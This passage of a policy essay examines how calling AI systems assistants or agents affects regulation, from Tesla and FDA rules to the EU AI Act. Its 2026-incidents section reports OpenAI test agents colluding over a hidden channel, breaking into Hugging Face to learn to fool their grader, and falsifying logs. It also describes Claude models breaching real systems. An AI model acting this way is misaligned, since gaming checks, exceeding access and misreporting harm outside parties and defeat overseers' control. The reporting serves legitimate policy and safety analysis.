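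The state soon rejected Uber's description. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registration of 16 cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. In March 2017, Uber said it would apply for a permit after all, Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017) reports.

Uber had moved cars to Arizona, which required no such permit, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Levandowski had told California that the cars were no different from any other because "highly trained vehicle operators" were monitoring them. A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, since operators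 can be distracted with or without one, but the crash shows how much his argument depended on people monitoring automated cars, which they do badly.

### Tesla's limousine service

Tesla has used the same exclusion with more success. In July 2025 it began carrying paying passengers in the San Francisco area, in cars running its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software with an employee in the driver's seat. By October it had completed over 40,000 rides, almost all of which used the software for at least part of the trip. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Tesla (2025) argued that a Level 2 system doesn't make a car autonomous because the driver is responsible for monitoring the road and intervening.

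The commission agrees. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) quotes Pat Tsen, a senior commission official, as saying that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Tesla holds the kind of permit a limousine company would, so it doesn't send the commission the data that companies such as Waymo must report, including the location of each trip, the miles driven, and every time a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs help from a remote operator.

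A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows what those reports can reveal. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening, requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo (2026) told the commission that it had logged 1,593 stoppages among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area. In over 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself, and some stoppages were unrelated to the dark lights. Tesla replied that its cars had completed every ride without interruption. This is plausible because each car had a driver, but the commission has no figures on how often drivers had to correct the software.

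The figures Tesla publishes voluntarily are less useful. It reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its driver-assistance technology in use, about a ninth of the US rate of one for every 702,000 miles. But the US figure includes old cars and difficult roads, and drivers can choose to use the software where driving is easy.

Waymo, which had an interest in the outcome as a competitor of Tesla, asked the commission to require a passenger's consent before any Level 2 ride, and to stop companies from calling such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2026) accepted that passengers should get notice but opposed requiring their consent, because at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system. It considered rules about names redundant, since the DMV could already punish misleading advertising. Tesla's filing has the same date, 13 February, as its legal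 complaint asking a court to overturn the DMV's finding that its advertising was misleading.

In a footnote to the same filing, Tesla wrote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. When that service started, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, according to The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025). The software may have differed between the two cities, but Tesla called its service autonomous in Texas, where this was good publicity, and assisted driving in California, where an autonomous service would have needed another permit.

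The commission included driver assistance in the scope of its new rulemaking (CPUC, 2025), but it has been slow to address it. The proposed *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), from September, covers exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on Level 2 rides. It has no legal force until the commissioners vote for it.

Tesla's software still gets some official attention. Federal rules require reports of certain crashes that involve driver assistance, and Tesla had reported three from the California service by October 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas. According to EVXL, the agency found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software didn't detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras and didn't warn the driver. Federal investigators can look for a safety defect in any car, autonomous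 or not, but they usually do so after crashes, whereas the reports that California requires from Waymo include cars that merely got stuck.

### What the name "Autopilot" did

California has also made the opposite objection, that Tesla's descriptions make its cars sound too autonomous. The DMV brought a case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over a claim that the system could complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names were misleading. A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to fix the "Autopilot" name or lose its dealer licence for a month.

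Tesla argued in 2023 that the DMV had known about both names for years and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*. It also claimed a right to free speech. In its later complaint, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they don't make the car autonomous. It added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied mostly on one law professor.

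In its latest decision, announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the DMV dropped the threat of suspension after accepting that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In October 2026, after German officials called that name misleading, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the American name (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

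Tesla was right that the DMV should have better evidence about consumers, and a survey had already supplied some. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported on telephone interviews with 2,005 American drivers in 2018. The interviewers asked each driver about two of five names for Level 2 systems, picked at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. The drivers heard the names without the brands or any description, and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on.

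For Autopilot, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other system name. Drivers were also more likely to think they could safely text, read a book or look at the scenery with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it would be fine to take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

The survey is good evidence that a name can change how much supervision people think a machine needs, since the drivers had only the name and their prior knowledge to go on. That prior knowledge complicates the result, because many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot and seen videos of people using it with no hands. The survey also measured opinions rather than driving. But according to IIHS, Autopilot was on in three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019, and each time the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

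The results provide less evidence about the word "assist". Super Cruise, one of the other four names, doesn't contain it, yet Teoh found that those four varied less among themselves than they differed from Autopilot. A name that suggests autonomy appears to make people less careful, but the results don't show that calling a system an assistant makes them more careful than a neutral name would.

### Software that advises doctors

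In medicine, the law exempts some software because it assists with decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Makers of exempt software don't need FDA review before selling it.

The software has to meet four conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

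Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the patient's kidney results and the guideline it applied. A doctor can check both and disagree. If another program uses a neural network to give the same advice and shows only a score, the doctor can accept or ignore the advice but can't review its basis. The second program should therefore still count as a medical device, even though a doctor makes the decision in both cases. A test based on what the doctor can find out is much better than one based on whether there is a human in the loop.

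Its main weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends, while a busy doctor may never open the explanation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and treated software for urgent decisions as a device because doctors would have no time to review the advice. Software companies objected that Congress had written no such limit into the law, and one industry coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance.

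The FDA moved closer to the companies' position in January 2026. It removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for urgent decisions, according to The National Law Review, but said it would consider urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a doctor can review the basis for the advice. It also said it generally wouldn't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects more products to reach the market without review. The current guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

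A program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows what can go wrong without a review. The FDA hadn't reviewed the program, which came from the records company Epic and was used by hundreds of American hospitals. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. The program is an imperfect example of the exemption, because the 2022 guidance made clear that software of this kind is a device. But hospitals had treated its output as advice for years, and it was outside researchers who discovered how poorly it performed.

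### Weapons that only recommend

The talks on autonomous weapons defined their subject in a way that almost completely excluded software that only gives advice. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, and set up a formal group of experts in 2016. The group's working description of an autonomous weapon is, in short, a system that can select a target and attack it without human intervention. Software that recommends a target falls outside this description if an officer approves the strike.

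There were sensible reasons for this. The treaty covers weapons, and a program that produces a list isn't obviously a weapon. Many of the governments and campaigners who wanted new rules were most alarmed by the idea of a machine deciding to kill. Several military powers, including the United States and Russia, already opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Because the group works by consensus, adding a second disputed subject would have made an agreement even less likely.

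In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that error rate held for the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

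On either account, Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on whether the approval involved any real judgment, but the Geneva definition doesn't depend on that. In this case, describing a system as one with human approval did keep a serious danger outside the main international talks. But the danger was mainly bad targeting and careless approval. Nobody reported that Lavender had done anything its operators hadn't asked it to do.

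Governments have since begun to discuss such systems in other forums. A US-led political declaration on military AI in 2023 expressly included decision support as well as weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general. The Secretary-General then collected governments' views, and the Assembly arranged further discussions in Geneva for 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross has pressed governments to consider how these tools affect the people who use them. Targeting software now gets more diplomatic attention, but none of these measures is binding, so they add no legal limits to the existing laws of war.

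### The EU AI Act

The first definition in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes an AI system as one that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers both programs that advise and programs that act, so a company can't avoid the Act just by calling its product an assistant.

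Most of the duties then depend on what people use the system for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit, education and policing. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list even if a manager makes the final choice. In American medicine, by contrast, leaving the decision to a professional helps a product qualify for an exemption.

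The Act makes an exception for modest kinds of help. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or polishes work a person has already finished. A program that puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that scores them wouldn't. The developer decides whether its system qualifies, and under the Act as adopted must document that judgment and register the system. More than 100 civil-society groups objected in 2023 that companies would be deciding whether the rules applied to them. Industry groups wanted the exception so that developers of trivial software wouldn't face heavy costs.

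The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a poor way to catch the risks of autonomous AI, because a high level of autonomy doesn't put a system on the list. A coding agent that works overnight with access to a company's servers isn't covered, since writing software isn't a high-risk use. A program that can only rank CVs is subject to far more requirements. For systems already on the list, the Act requires human oversight in proportion to their autonomy and calls for overseers to be aware of the danger of relying too much on the output.

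The Act deals with this partly through separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group, and officials deciding whether a model belongs can consider, among other things, its autonomy and access to tools. The code of practice that explains these duties, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess. These are the European rules that matter most for autonomous AI, and a company has the same duties under them whether it sells such a model as a copilot or as an agent.

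### The American bills of 2026

American lawmakers have also started to write rules that apply to models whatever their makers call the products. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user.

Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside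 AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

This last provision addresses autonomous AI risk most directly. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to speed up a website, and it breaks into another company's server to get more computing power. The user didn't ask for the break-in and probably couldn't have foreseen it. Under the draft, the developer could owe the other company damages even if its advertisements said the user was in charge. California is already suing OpenAI over a real break-in by its agents, so existing law may cover some of these cases, but with a clear rule the victim wouldn't have to argue about who was directing the software.

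Liability works only after the damage, and only if somebody can pay for it. Most of the draft's other measures would not start for 18 months. Deciding what counts as unintended could also be hard when a user gives a vague instruction and the agent interprets it badly.

### Who can prevent the harm?

The best argument for regulating assistance more lightly is that it puts responsibility on the person who can stop the harm. A driver watching the road can brake, and a doctor who understands a recommendation can reject it. If nobody is in the driver's seat, only the company can prevent a crash, so it makes sense for the state to require more of it. The San Francisco power cut supports this argument, because Waymo's cars had to wait for overworked people elsewhere while Tesla's drivers could look at the junction and drive through.

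The defence is weaker when the person is present but can't do much. Uber's operator in Tempe could brake but wasn't watching the road. An officer with 20 seconds to decide can refuse a target but has almost no way of knowing whether he should. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people in these positions fail, so lawmakers had a warning. The FDA handles the problem best because it considers whether the person can review the advice and, now, how much time there is to do so, while California considers only whether the car needs a driver.

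Light regulation of assistance can also hide whether the person is preventing harm. Suppose Tesla's software would have caused a crash once in every 2,000 rides, but the drivers prevented every one. Over 40,000 rides, they would have prevented 20 crashes, and the service would have looked as safe as one whose software made no mistakes. California could keep treating these cars as ordinary cars and still require Tesla to report how often its drivers take over. Officials would then have a much better idea of what to expect if Tesla applied to remove the drivers.

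## 2025–2026: assistant products become agents

Between late 2024 and the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google began offering software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. They called it agentic but mostly kept the older words too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and people disagreed about whether to say the agents or OpenAI had done it.

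### Old names for new products

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which it called "an agent that can go to the web to perform tasks for you". Operator used its own browser for tasks such as ordering groceries, and handed control back to the user for logging in and paying. On 17 July OpenAI built these abilities into ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. People reach it through the same chat window they use for ordinary questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that users of such a window may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential actions in the real world.

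Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for the "agentic era". Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, wrote that new agents would bring Google closer to its vision of a "universal assistant". Google thus presented agents as a kind of assistant.

In October 2024, Microsoft announced that customers would be able to build autonomous agents with Copilot Studio, and it continued to call Copilot an assistant. According to Staufer and colleagues, an agent made with Copilot Studio can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and complete its task without any human involvement. Somebody has to design the agent beforehand, but it can then work without the human pilot that the name "Copilot" implies.

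Anthropic preferred the word "collaborator". When it released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, it called the product an "active collaborator" that would keep the user in the loop at every step. Three months later it described its new Claude 4 models as a large step towards a "virtual collaborator", though it also reported that one customer had left Claude working independently for seven hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) contrasted the conversations "between a user and an assistant" of a year earlier with the long-running tasks that increasingly made up Claude's work.

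These companies were all open about the autonomy, because it was what they were selling. Anthropic's announcement mentioned the seven hours on the same page that used the word "collaborator". But a buyer can no longer tell from the names "assistant" or "copilot" whether the software waits for approval.

The search company Perplexity went further and used the word "assistant" to argue about which rules applied to its product. Its Comet browser works at the top two of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed, and users can't easily step in once it has started a task. Many websites publish a file that asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Perplexity argued that its agents could ignore these files when fetching something for a user, since AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet didn't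 identify itself as an agent. Like Uber in San Francisco, Perplexity used a description of its product to argue that it was exempt from a rule for machines, though this rule was only a voluntary convention.

### What Anthropic's Economic Index measures

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The reports classify conversations as automation or augmentation, so they seem well suited to tracking the change from assistants to agents.

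Software labels each conversation by how the person and Claude work together. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a task with little or no further input. Automation can be *directive*, as when someone asks Claude to translate a document, or a *feedback loop*, as when someone asks it to edit an email and then to make the tone more casual. Augmentation covers more collaborative conversations, in which people work on something with Claude, learn from Claude or ask it to check what they have done.

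Augmentation made up about 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in the first report. By September 2025 it had fallen to about 47%, slightly below automation. It rose to 52% in November and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. But among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, Anthropic classified 77% of uses as automation in September 2025.

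Oddly, augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai just as agents were becoming popular. People may have moved the tasks they wanted to delegate into Claude Code and kept the more collaborative ones on Claude.ai. The business figures are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), augmentation rose slightly among business uses too and automation fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic acknowledged in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

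The June report puts more weight on another measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. For example, people writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but typically gave a single prompt in Claude Code.

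The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, which suggests that the product affects how much people delegate even when the underlying model is similar. However, people may open Claude Code because they already want to delegate, and the products differ in what they can do as well as in how Anthropic describes them.

Neither measure shows how dangerous Claude's actions are. Asking for a translation and leaving counts as automation, but the worst likely result is a bad translation. An engineer who spends an afternoon working with Claude on a hospital's live database is augmenting, and a mistake there could be serious. The autonomy scale rates how much judgment a task leaves to Claude, so designing a presentation would rate higher than following an exact instruction to delete every customer record.

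Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Those who automated more were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job, and about three less economic aspects of work, such as its meaning. These are the concerns Brynjolfsson and other economists raised about augmentation. A rising share of augmentation might be good news for workers, but it isn't evidence that people have AI under control.

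### What companies disclose about their agents

The AI Agent Index is more relevant to the question of control. Staufer and colleagues collected public information about 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and recorded 45 facts about each. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Eight of the facts the researchers looked for about each of the 30 agents concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of these 240 facts, or 56%. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

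Disclosure varied greatly between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on just one. Companies that build the most advanced models published tests for catastrophic risks and autonomy, while companies selling agents for office work mostly treated safety as data security and compliance with standards. These office agents lacked information on 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for the chat products.

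This pattern resembles the earlier contrast between companies that set out to build very powerful AI and companies that sold assistants. But companies that sell office platforms usually run them on another company's model and let customers design the agents, so they control less of the result. They may also assume that the model's developer has done the safety testing. The index included only fairly autonomous products, so we can't tell from it whether products with milder names get less testing than equally autonomous ones called "agents".

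IBM's first principle is that AI should augment people, but agents built on its watsonx platform can run without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues list watsonx among four products with no documented way to stop an agent. There may well be a way that IBM hadn't documented, but the omission is surprising for a company that wants people to stay in charge.

The popularity of the word "agent" doesn't seem to have made companies much more open about safety. "Agentic" became a buzzword in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), and new products worked for longer without people. "But we don't see more information on the safety of these systems," Leon Staufer said. Companies could be studying the risks privately, which a count of public documents would miss.

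### What IBM's developers worry about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams for *The Perils of Agency*. All were building agents for users and had tried to address some of the risks. Each developer ranked five risks they had already said were relevant to their product and explained the order.

Many of the developers were well aware that an agent might do something it shouldn't. Eight raised the danger that it would break the rules they had set, and ten worried about the tools and systems it was connected to. IBM's security team had noticed one developer's agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which could make a computer unusable.

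They gave priority to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how bad a failure would be once the product was in use. Eleven considered regulation, and nine considered clients' concerns or current business goals. One put off addressing the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". Among the reasons for giving risks lower priority, 22 of the 35 mentioned the engineering effort needed to reduce them, and 15 said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job.

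A developer whom Lee and colleagues call P26 described the agent as "just a tool for the office worker" and suggested that if the tool doesn't work well, "the office worker is to blame". But the same developer said the agent's central risk was that it would break its rules, and that the constraints on it "are not really constraints". P26 still saw the agent's autonomy, but thinking of it as a tool made it easier to blame the user for the consequences. Another developer took the opposite view, that a company shouldn't fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

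Developers often reduced the risks by making their agents less autonomous. Some required a person to confirm certain actions, and one replaced an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". The study still classified that product as agentic, so the word "agent" can overstate a system's autonomy, just as "copilot" can understate it.

These views come from people at one company who had already worked on the risks, and the researchers prompted them with lists of principles and possible harms. Developers elsewhere may think about the risks less. Commercial motives partly favored safety, since an agent that deletes a client's files is bad for business. That incentive is weakest when the harm falls on someone who is neither a client nor a user.

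### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. One of the models was a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly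 to find out how that program worked.

OpenAI had first described the motive differently, writing on 21 July that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to get the answers (OpenAI, 2026). METR's version is more worrying because learning how to manipulate the grader would let a model cheat on every test, whereas stealing the answers helps with only one. METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

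The attack was an attempt to cheat, but most of the agents already had the answer they needed to submit. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program made no such check, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". Wiener had worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal too effectively, but these agents were also mistaken about how to achieve their goal, a high score.

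Some of the agents recognised that they were going too far. One agent's written reasoning included the words "This is arguably unauthorized" and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution". Another reasoned that it shouldn't damage real systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent's stated reasoning isn't always the real cause of its actions, but these passages at least show that the agents had the information they needed to stop.

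METR had good access but a narrow assignment. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stood by its conclusions. The assignment did not cover the earlier warning signs or OpenAI's own investigation, so METR could say much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI should have prevented it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

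Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In the headline of its first statement, OpenAI announced that it was partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation", and did not mention an attacker. In August, the company more bluntly called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

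California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and described the same events as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismissed "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argued that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. CalMatters' headline that day, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), used the word Bonta had rejected, though in quotation marks.

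These descriptions don't contradict each other. If a tiger escapes through a gate that zookeepers knew was broken and bites someone, the zoo is responsible even though nobody directed the tiger to bite. Bonta's argument even depends on the agents being autonomous and hard to control, because the more dangerous the models were known to be, the more careful OpenAI should have been. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat, and try to deceive the systems monitoring them.

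There is good evidence that OpenAI had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

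OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's four cases support what he said about the problem, but they don't help OpenAI much on the question of responsibility, since a danger known throughout an industry is easier to foresee.

The lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to penalise each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. The dispute over wording could affect the case, because it would be harder to blame OpenAI for failing to prevent the agents' behaviour if the court accepted that it was a surprise. Describing agents as autonomous could then leave nobody to blame, whereas Uber had described a self-driving car as assisted driving and blamed the driver.

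In the *Noema* essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. A rogue AI would be intelligent enough to overpower everyone, yet unable to notice that it was carrying out an instruction in an absurd way. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. A language model, Archer thinks, only extends the "plot" it has been given. On this view, apparent rebellion is a limit of the model's intelligence, and the model can't take responsibility for what it does.

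Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, is right that the agents needn't have wanted freedom or resented their makers. But there is no contradiction if a system can be extremely good at breaking into computers and bad at questioning its instructions, as OpenAI's agents apparently were. The people who worried most about losing control of AI, from Wiener to Yudkowsky, described a machine that pursues a goal without regard for anything its makers left out, so Archer is mainly disputing whether to call it "rogue".

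The agents' doubts about whether they had permission are also a problem for the essay. Archer could reply that the agents were only writing what a conscientious hacker in a story might write. That may be true, but then it is hard to see what evidence could show that a model had questioned its plan. Engineers trying to prevent another attack don't have to settle this, because they need the next agent to stop when it expresses such a doubt, whether or not the doubt is genuine.

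Others resisted the word for more practical reasons. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wanted to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, had already urged people to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how organisations use AI. Staufer and colleagues similarly explain in a footnote that some of their own words, such as "pursue" and "choose", are shorthand that could mislead readers about AI and obscure the people and institutions around it.

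This is a real risk, but it is hard to explain what happened at Hugging Face without saying that agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and recruited others. A report that mentioned only a misconfigured network would leave out why the network's faults mattered so much. METR described the agents this way because it was investigating their behaviour, and nothing in its account excuses OpenAI.

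### What made people pay attention?

Interest in agents rose sharply in 2025, when more than twice as many academic papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" as in the previous five years combined. But many of those papers were about building agents, and companies' safety disclosures didn't keep up. This suggests that the word "agent" was not enough to sharply increase concern about autonomous AI.

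The weeks before the attack are even better evidence, because OpenAI's staff described the models as autonomous agents rather than copilots, believed it, and still didn't watch them closely enough. They knew the agents were good at hacking and were running a test to find out how good. Yet they missed the importance of the messages in May, let the evaluation continue in June, and resumed testing after dealing with a related security problem in early July.

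The response was much stronger once another company had suffered. Three days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure from elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and brought in METR. Bonta announced his investigation in September. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's trouble prompted others to examine their own tests, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

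Rising capability also contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow the scaling of its most advanced models. When the company announced the slowdown in August, it cited both the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach its "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It didn't say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

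The incident also required capable agents. In April 2023 somebody gave an early autonomous agent, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it couldn't do much else. Its makers described it in extremely alarming terms, yet no government sued anyone. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, but they were capable enough to break into a real company in the process.

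## What studies of language and risk perception have measured

In most of the cases so far, the description of a machine changed along with the machine, so their effects are hard to separate. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing different people the same work under different names. Few have done this with AI, and they have mostly measured how carefully people check its output, how far they trust it and whom they blame for its mistakes. These are separate from whether people worry about AI acting on its own.

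### Changing only the name

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question, in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance to review and sign off on the same five documents, which had errors planted in them. The researchers told some managers that the work came from an AI tool they used, others that it came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that it came from a human employee called Alex.

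Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But it did make a difference among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught roughly 37% of the errors, compared with 44% for those who thought they were checking a tool's output. They asked for additional review about 72% of the time, compared with 50%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

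Emma Wiles used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the effect in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may begin to think Steve made it. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a manager who told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin and said that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

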